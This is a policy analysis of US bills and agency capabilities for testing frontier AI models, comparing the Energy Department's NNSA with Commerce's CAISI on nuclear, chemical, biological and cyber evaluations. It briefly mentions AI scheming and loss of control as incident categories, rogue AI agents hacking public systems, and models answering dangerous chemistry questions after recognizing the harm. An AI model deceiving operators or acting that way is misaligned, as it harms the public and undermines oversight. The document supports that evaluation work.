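A president can revoke Executive Order 14409 at any time, and DOE or Commerce can leave their 2024 agreement on 30 days' notice, so a lasting decision about who evaluates frontier models would have to come from Congress. One Senate bill would create a mandatory testing program at DOE, but at least four later proposals would give the main role to Commerce.

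### A mandatory program at DOE

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and every developer of an "advanced" system would have to take part.

A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level that President Biden's order used for reporting. DOE could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, so the threshold could quickly become outdated. It is also a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on weapons-related research would be exempt.

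DOE would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who run it. Red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, DOE would also arrange blind evaluations and classified assessments by independent outsiders.

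Some of the definitions are too broad to measure. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. Incidents also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test of a single model could predict.

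The bill's requirements for companies are much firmer. On request, a developer would have to give DOE its model's code, training data and weights, and details of how it trained the model. A company that refused, or released a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

If a model did badly, DOE would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill sets no pass mark and does not let DOE block a release because of the results. It bans release only by developers who are not taking part or have not supplied what DOE requested, so a company that was taking part and had supplied it could arguably release its model before DOE finished the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* therefore overstates the bill when it says developers would have to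 submit their models for testing before they can sell them.

The bill also has no transition period. The ban on release would apply as soon as the bill became law, though DOE could take up to 90 days to create the program that companies would have to join.

DOE would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. If DOE took the full 90 days to set up the program, the first version could draw on only nine months of testing. The plan would have to cover possible licensing rules, monitoring of AI hardware, and whether oversight needs a new agency, so DOE could recommend giving the job to another agency. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

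### Why DOE?

The bill's statement of purposes explains why Congress needs test data but not why DOE should collect it. The text does not mention nuclear weapons, NNSA or the national laboratories. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors argued "industry-led evaluations are not enough" when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. That is a reason for the government to test models, but Commerce could also do the testing.

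Two provisions help explain the choice of DOE, which has protected nuclear weapon designs for decades. The tests would be classified, and DOE could collect the weights of the most capable American models, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The politics of 2025 may also have influenced the choice. FedScoop contrasted the proposal with President Trump's turn away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety, and Commerce had dropped the word "safety" from its center's name four months earlier.

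The essay *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports the bill. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, but does not necessarily represent the institute's views. It praises the bill for requiring disclosure before release and for taking superintelligence seriously. It also identifies a gap, because companies would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it internally. The bill gives DOE slightly more power than this suggests. Its definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, so DOE could try to request information at that stage. But DOE would have to know about the run first, and nothing in the bill would oblige the company to report it.

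Other critics think the bill goes too far. The blog Chemical Facility Security News argued in October 2025 that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was already regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. It also pointed out that the bill provides no new money, which is a serious weakness because DOE would have to pay for the program from funds Congress had approved for other work. By contrast, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 began with a large authorization.

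The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. A year later, senators said that neither it nor the other AI bills under discussion were advancing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Hawley and Blumenthal sent their letter the same week, after groups of rogue AI agents hacked public websites and systems. There appears to have been no vote since.

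### The House bill on CAISI

In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators that included Mitt Romney listed DOE and Commerce among the possible locations for an AI oversight office. The bill that followed, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have placed the office in Commerce, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

The House Science Committee also chose Commerce in June 2026. Its *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law and keep it at NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. MeriTalk traces the idea to a bipartisan House task force in the previous Congress, which the bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, helped lead.

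Testing would remain voluntary. A developer could agree to classified or unclassified evaluations for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological ones. The center would have no power to make or enforce rules, so a developer could release its model even after a bad result. The center could publish its evaluations, but it would need the developer's consent to disclose information the developer had supplied.

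The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to be candid, but it could lead to disputes over nuclear information. If a company gave CAISI a model that turned out to produce Restricted Data, the bill does not settle whether DOE could use CAISI's findings to restrict the model. The company might argue that DOE could not. DOE would presumably reply that the test results were the government's own information and that the Atomic Energy Act still applied.

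The bill requires the center's director to consult the Secretary of Energy, along with several other officials, but guarantees DOE no other role. It does not name DOE among the agencies that would help define which AI systems the center covers, though the director could add DOE. Under the 2024 agreement, by contrast, DOE intends to lead all nuclear and radiological evaluations. The departments could keep following that agreement, which the bill would not cancel. But the bill would give CAISI a basis in law for testing models on nuclear risks, while DOE's claim to lead those tests would still rest on a nonbinding document.

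The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. It would authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave the center for 2026, and let the center hire up to 15 technical experts under special pay rules. Obernolte called the money "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September the full House had not taken up this bill or any other AI bill that committees approved that summer.

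### Three stronger bills, all at Commerce

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These organizations would review whether a company's safety policies and protections were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

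The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), a June document from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office on an earlier draft, says the sponsors preferred private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues instead that Congress can't just pay CAISI to run the necessary tests, because those tests don't exist yet, and that licensing would draw money and talent into inventing them. This is plausible for tests of deception or loss of control, where small private groups such as METR already do some of the best work.

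Private verification is much less plausible for nuclear weapons. Under the July text, a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to mass casualties by providing nuclear weapons help that "is not publicly available". Information that anyone can find elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count. A private verifier without access to Restricted Data could not reliably tell public information from non-public. A model that assembles a secret design from scattered public facts would be even harder to judge. The bill's list of what the licensing rules must contain does not include security clearances. The bill does allow expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licenses, and DOE's weapons scientists would be obvious candidates for a nuclear panel.

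The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one the company used only internally. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that Congress would give these duties to an office that the bill barely establishes. The July text introduces the new Under Secretary in its list of definitions.

By early December, Trahan had revised the bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would put a new regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.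 Like FRONTIER, it relies on private verifiers.

The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wanted outsiders to review companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Secretary of Commerce would be able to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

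| Proposal | Who evaluates | What a developer must do | If a model seems dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | DOE | Take part and hand over code, data and weights on request | DOE reports the risks but cannot block release over them |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Nothing, unless it signs an agreement | CAISI can report its findings but has no power to enforce them |
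| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Publish a safety framework and, if very large, undergo an outside assessment | Commerce can suspend or restrict the model |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, under a Commerce regulator | Get approval before release | The government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Allow tests before internal use and release, and meet safety standards | Commerce can block release |

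Hashim and colleagues describe no role for DOE in any of the three Commerce bills they compare, but their comparison is short and may have left one out. Each plan would still need DOE's help with nuclear risks. Even the SAFE AI draft's evaluators, who would have the best access to models, would need a classified copy of a model to ask it questions containing Restricted Data, and probably a weapons laboratory to run that copy.

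### Prospects

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress. That improves the odds for Trahan's and Schiff's bills, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

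A veto is quite possible. In September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, but his administration has since moved somewhat toward outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This arrangement is closer to the private verification in FRONTIER and MONITOR than to a government testing program at DOE.

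### The case for each department

DOE's supporters can point to its long experience guarding technology that is both useful and extremely dangerous. That experience matters a great deal if the law forces companies to hand over their weights, because a government collection of frontier models would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. CAISI would have to build comparable protection or borrow it.

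But the history of nuclear oversight is also an argument against DOE. The Atomic Energy Commission, from which DOE inherited the weapons laboratories, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted, and gave regulation to a separate agency. DOE now promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, and its laboratories use models from companies it would have to test. A bad test result could embarrass a partner or delay one of DOE's own projects.

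Commerce has a similar conflict, since its mission is to help American business, and CAISI depends on companies' goodwill for access. The House bill would make that dependence law, but only for five years. But good relations with industry also help in practice. CAISI already has agreements with several leading developers, while a new DOE program would begin by demanding its first models under threat of fines.

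NIST's experience in measurement also better suits much of the work in these bills. Deciding whether a test of deception is reliable, or whether two laboratories would get the same score, is mainly a measurement problem. DOE's laboratories can do such research too, as Argonne's work on scientific models shows, but their expertise in nuclear weapons doesn't help with it. DOE has even less expertise in labor markets and civil liberties, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would add to its tests.

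The best objection to placing evaluation in Commerce is that CAISI is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, models could be released before it finished evaluating them. If the evaluator could block releases instead, staff shortages would delay the companies. DOE has many more scientists, but the Senate bill gives it no money to move any of them to this work.

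Secrecy also counts against DOE, because outside researchers can't check classified tests. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not require DOE to publish even a summary. CAISI's advantage here has shrunk since it stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, and the House bill would leave publication optional.

Few of these arguments require a single department to do everything. A bill that places evaluation in Commerce could still give DOE the lead on nuclear and radiological tests, require CAISI to share its access to models, and pay the weapons laboratories for their time. A clause in Biden's 2024 memorandum gave DOE that lead, but Congress has not yet put it into law.

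## What the Energy Department and the Commerce center can each do, and where they compete

To test frontier models for danger, an agency needs classified reference knowledge, staff with clearances, secure computers, early access to models, and money. It should also be free to publish and independent of the companies it tests. DOE is stronger than CAISI on knowledge, clearances and computers, while CAISI has better access to models. Neither does well on publication or independence, and their spending is hard to compare because NNSA gives no separate figure for AI testing.

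### Knowledge, staff, computers and access

NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science program studies improvised nuclear devices, radioactive "dirty bombs" and lost or stolen foreign weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, it also leads NNSA's efforts to understand how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Five national laboratories support its technical work, and its experts exchange classified information with Britain and France. NNSA wants to keep enough of these experts to make "timely evaluations" of nuclear and radiological knowledge in frontier models.

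CAISI has nothing comparable and doesn't seem to be trying to build anything like it. For fiscal year 2027, NIST asked Congress for 34 more positions at the center, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offense. None of the job titles mentions nuclear weapons, and NIST's explanation of the request covers cyber, chemical and biological threats but not nuclear ones. Getting clearances would be a smaller problem, because NIST already requires the center's employees to be US citizens.

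DOE's computers are less ready for this work than its long experience with classified systems suggests. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies to replace outdated technology, is funding an NNSA project called *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund's description of the project states that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The project began in December 2025, ten months after President Biden's deadline for DOE to seek the ability to run rapid tests. Agencies asking for money have a reason to stress their shortcomings, but the description is still good evidence that NNSA had not fully reached that goal.

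NNSA could already test some models by November 2024, when it was red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Testing one company's models over many months is much easier than testing every important new model in the few weeks before its release.

CAISI has more access than NNSA because it has agreements with five leading developers. NNSA's only publicly known testing partnership with a developer is with Anthropic.

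### Who spends more?

NNSA is far larger than CAISI, but most of its money goes to maintaining and building nuclear weapons. The figures below come from the Department of Energy, NIST and *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress to House appropriators.

| Budget | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA, total | $25.4 billion | $32.8 billion |
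| NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science program | $148 million | $200 million |
| All AI work at NIST | $56 million | $73 million |
| CAISI | $10 million | $27 million |

Nuclear Threat Science has about 15 times CAISI's appropriation, but it also pays for experiments with explosives and nuclear materials, assessments of foreign weapons and studies of new reactors. It would have to spend about 7 percent of its budget on AI testing to match CAISI, and NNSA does not say whether it spends that much.

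The Technology Modernization Fund project is the closest thing to an NNSA budget line for AI testing. Its $28.4 million also covers software for tracking wildfires and assessing radiation emergencies, and the fund does not report the AI share. If the three parts were equal, AI would get about $9.5 million, and some of that would go to building models instead of testing them. NNSA had committed only $7.8 million across all three parts at the fund's latest count. DOE has a much larger budget than CAISI, but the public figures don't show that it spends more on testing AI.

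CAISI has somewhat more money than its appropriation. It borrowed $10 million from the same fund, spread over two years, so IFP puts its current funding at about $15 million. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI has roughly 30 staff, a third as many as its British counterpart. The British institute's annual allocation is also about eight times CAISI's, according to ABC News.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a basic version that would run core tests and do little else. The administration's request would pay for roughly the basic version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier ones. The 34 new positions would about double CAISI's staff.

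The request gives the center $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $28 million. The slides also show that the administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget by 28 percent, not counting projects that Congress had earmarked. CAISI would grow while NIST as a whole shrank, which could make it harder for the center to borrow experts from NIST's other laboratories.

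### The division by field

The formal division of work is clearest in the nuclear field and becomes less clear in the others:

| Field | Who leads | Who supports | Where DOE and CAISI both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through NNSA | CAISI, mainly by arranging access | Possibly questions from open literature |
| Chemical | CAISI for unclassified tests; no agreed leader for classified ones | DOE and Homeland Security | Unclassified tests |
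| Biological | The same as for chemical | DOE and Homeland Security | Unclassified tests and studies of uplift |
| Cyber | NSA for classified benchmarks, CAISI for unclassified tests | DOE, on energy systems | Threats to the power grid |

DOE's lead in nuclear testing is based on a nonbinding agreement, but a House bill introduced in July 2026 would give it a firmer basis. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as directing NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. The bill had one cosponsor, a Democrat. It is much narrower than the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal and would put DOE in charge of nuclear evaluation, where its advantage is greatest.

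Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Adler considers CAISI essential for this. He may be right about secrets held by many agencies, but for nuclear secrets CAISI would need DOE to write the questions and grade the answers. IFP also expects CAISI to develop nuclear, chemical, biological and explosives tests with DOE or Homeland Security.

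CAISI's work in chemistry shows how much testers can do without classified information. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, which builds AI tests for public and private customers. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the resulting benchmark, DualChem, which Scale released in October 2026.

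DualChem has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules. An honest chemist might ask them, but the answers could also help someone make a weapon. Experts selected the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model can simply refuse.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. With 600 questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error for that top score is:

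1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.038

That is about four percentage points either way, so the benchmark can distinguish the best models from typical ones but can't reliably rank two models that score a point or two apart.

The models did worse at judging risk than at chemistry. Their ratings of a question's danger often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even after identifying a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer can act on this finding without a clearance by training its model to weigh risks and benefits better.

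DualChem doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. A correct answer may be of little use to a person without equipment or practice, as the Los Alamos biology study suggested. Scale also keeps the test data private to prevent developers from training models on it, so outside chemists can't check every question. Still, the public knows the benchmark's size, general method and main results, much more than it knows about NNSA's tests.

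Some chemical questions would still need a classified test, for example if the detail missing from a published synthesis were secret. DOE could host such a test, but its advantage would be smaller than in nuclear testing because much of the government's chemical weapons expertise is in the Defense Department.

DOE and CAISI could most easily duplicate each other's work in biology. CAISI employs biological security experts and leads the unclassified tests, while DOE's laboratories have biologists and can run studies in which people handle real equipment. They could avoid duplication by dividing the sequence that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended, with CAISI running the quick tests and the laboratories running the few large studies. Neither department appears to have announced such an arrangement.

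DOE's role is smallest in cyber testing, where it can mainly help with tests on energy systems. NSA already works with CAISI. Some officials want to route testing through NSA, while others told Gold that only CAISI has the right staff and that NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

### Is there a rivalry?

There is plenty of evidence that officials are fighting over who should test AI, but little that DOE is involved. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" in spring 2026 among the Commerce Department, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to test models, and aides who opposed regulation. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that this would drive companies away from voluntary testing and make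 other countries see it as a weapon.

Neither The Next Web nor Gold mentions DOE as a contender. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter supporting the government's capacity to evaluate AI. He sent copies to the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, NSA and the White House chief of staff, but not to the Energy Secretary (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). This could mean that DOE is satisfied with its nuclear role, or that few people in Washington think of it as a general tester of AI. There is no public sign that DOE has tried to take over CAISI's work.

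DOE and CAISI could compete for money, but mostly indirectly. Congress funds DOE and NIST through different appropriations bills, so money for Nuclear Threat Science doesn't normally come out of CAISI's budget. Both drew on the Technology Modernization Fund, but there is no evidence that one award reduced the other.

DOE and CAISI probably want some of the same people, since few experts understand both machine learning and weapons. In NIST's request, salaries for the new technical staff average about $144,000 or $169,000, depending on the grade, and AI companies can easily pay more. Laboratory staff work for contractors and are outside the civil-service pay scale, which may give DOE an advantage over CAISI. But there are no public reports of either poaching the other's staff, and AI companies are a stronger competitor for both. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House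 hearing in July that he wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. IFP suggests that partner agencies temporarily assign staff to CAISI as a stopgap, so DOE could lend it experts instead of competing for them.

The most plausible source of conflict between DOE and CAISI is a company's time before a release, which is hard to share. No developer appears to have said publicly that it had to choose between them.

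The evidence of cooperation is stronger, though it consists mostly of arrangements to work together. The two departments have their 2024 agreement, DOE belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI's agreements with companies let other agencies' experts take part in tests. Anthropic used findings from both departments in assessing Claude Opus 4. There is no published example, however, of a model that DOE and CAISI tested together.

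The White House has probably done more to hinder cooperation than any rivalry between the Energy Department and CAISI. Days after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, the White House had it delete the announcement from its website, Gold reports. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. If the center obeyed, it would have struggled to run a taskforce meant to bring agencies together. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes continued competition for control of AI policy, although CAISI was reportedly going to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for models.

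### Testing a partner

DOE's laboratories buy models from AI companies, run them on the laboratories' own computers and use them for research. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic also joined the Genesis Mission. So DOE has partnerships with all five developers whose testing agreements CAISI has announced.

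These relationships could become hard to give up. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* describes turning AI into "national strategic scientific infrastructure". If a laboratory's scientists depend on a model every day, its managers have a reason to hope the model passes a safety test. If it does badly, they might have to restrict it, renegotiate a contract or explain why they installed it.

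The startup Reflection AI, for example, will supply models that DOE can adapt to its own data, and will use DOE's computers as it deploys them across Genesis projects. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the company is to be the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 laboratories. In May, the company also planned to release a frontier open-weight model later in the year. NNSA would have good reason to test such a model before release, but DOE, its parent department, would have a stake in the company's success.

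DOE's organization offers some protection against conflicts of interest. NNSA's work on AI threats belongs to its counterterrorism program, while the under secretary for science runs the Genesis Mission. Testers at NNSA therefore don't report to the manager of the Genesis Mission, though both programs ultimately answer to the Energy Secretary and may rely on the same laboratories. DOE could strengthen this separation by barring people who work on a research partnership with a company from testing that company's models, and by letting testers report a dangerous result without the laboratory director's approval.

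CAISI has conflicts too. It depends on companies' goodwill, and NIST justified the 2027 request partly by promising to speed up worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A center with that aim may find it awkward to report that a Chinese model is safer than an American one. But CAISI doesn't run the government's largest AI science program, so it has less to lose if a particular company's model fails a test.

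### The security risks of partnership

CSIS is more concerned about spies than about biased testing. The laboratories keep their weapons systems on isolated networks, but they and their partners often prepare data, train models and share results on less restricted ones. A hacker looking for a company's model weights might break into one of the less restricted networks and also find information about nuclear-related work.

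The United States could also mistake a hacker's theft of commercial secrets for an attempt to explore nuclear systems, and retaliate much more severely than it would against ordinary industrial espionage. CSIS thinks this danger could deter some attackers, but it makes a mistake more harmful when an attack does occur.

More partners also give attackers more places to try. A group that can't get into a weapons laboratory may find a smaller company or university with access to the same data. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. CSIS recommends that the government renew the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. It also wants strict identity checks for DOE's planned science cloud, with the most sensitive data kept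 inside the laboratories.

These worries have reasonable answers. The order creating the Genesis Mission, issued after the CSIS analysis, requires careful vetting of users and uniform security rules for outside partners. These requirements cover much of the recommendation about the science cloud, at least on paper. CSIS accepts that the partnerships have security benefits, because AI could help the laboratories find weaknesses in the nuclear stockpile and detect intruders. It gives no example of a break-in through a laboratory's AI partnership.

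A company's model weights may be safer on an isolated laboratory network than in the company's own data center, though each extra copy is another target for a spy or dishonest employee. Large research partnerships with many outside users are harder to protect. DOE could therefore do more classified testing without taking on all the risks of the Genesis Mission.

### Could the laboratories be outside assessors?

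Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research and development centers to check NSA's benchmark. Liu compares this to the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and federal officials decide whether to approve it. The centers Liu names all work for the Defense Department, but 16 of DOE's 17 laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers.

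That status is useful because federal purchasing rules call for such centers to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest. DOE's laboratories would struggle to meet that standard when assessing a partner's model, but they might do better at assessing the test. For example, Oak Ridge could check whether NSA's benchmark gives consistent scores without deciding whether any partner's model should count as dangerous.

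One weapons laboratory could check another's work on NNSA's own tests. The government founded Lawrence Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two have long reviewed each other's weapons work. If Los Alamos red teamed a model, Livermore could grade a sample of the answers without seeing the original grades. This would catch mistakes and careless judgments, but it would do less about shared conflicts of interest, because all three weapons laboratories have used OpenAI's model on Venado.

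British experts might provide a more independent check, since they don't depend on DOE's budget. NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science program already has classified exchanges with them. The American company would have to agree to share its model or the results, and the two governments would have to decide whether their existing nuclear agreement covers this kind of work.

### What secrecy costs

Classification keeps a test from being used as a guide to building weapons, but it also makes errors harder to find. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of output to see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the question was flawed. Thousands of researchers can look for such flaws in a public benchmark, but only a small number of cleared people can check a classified nuclear test, and many of them may work for the laboratories that wrote it.

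If 6 percent of the answers in a secret test's key were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 94 percent, and its developer might conclude that it still had gaps in its knowledge. If the errors were mostly in the hardest questions, testers could underestimate the abilities that matter most. Because the test is secret, outside experts who might quickly notice the errors would never see it.

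Developers also learn less from a secret result. Every company can learn what to fix from Scale's finding that models answer questions they recognize as dangerous. Anthropic gets only a summary from NNSA, and other companies may not get even that. Safety researchers outside the government can't use the secret findings to study why a model revealed something dangerous or whether a new safeguard works on other models.

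The public and most members of Congress can't check for themselves whether NNSA has tested a new model, how the model performed, or whether the program deserves more money. Companies can also benefit from the secrecy, because a developer can truthfully say that government experts tested its model without anyone learning whether those experts were worried.

CAISI's reports used to supply some of the missing evidence. NIST set a target of four published reports on frontier models in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it, but CAISI has halted publication, which makes either target doubtful. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, 2026, so the halt either came after that date or did not cover every report. Most of these reports need not contain nuclear secrets, so the government could resume publishing them without changing any secrecy law.

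NNSA could also publish more without revealing weapons information. A yearly report could say how many models NNSA tested, how many of those it tested before release, and how long the tests took. If the report came out on a fixed date and named no models, readers could not infer anything about a particular model from its not being mentioned.
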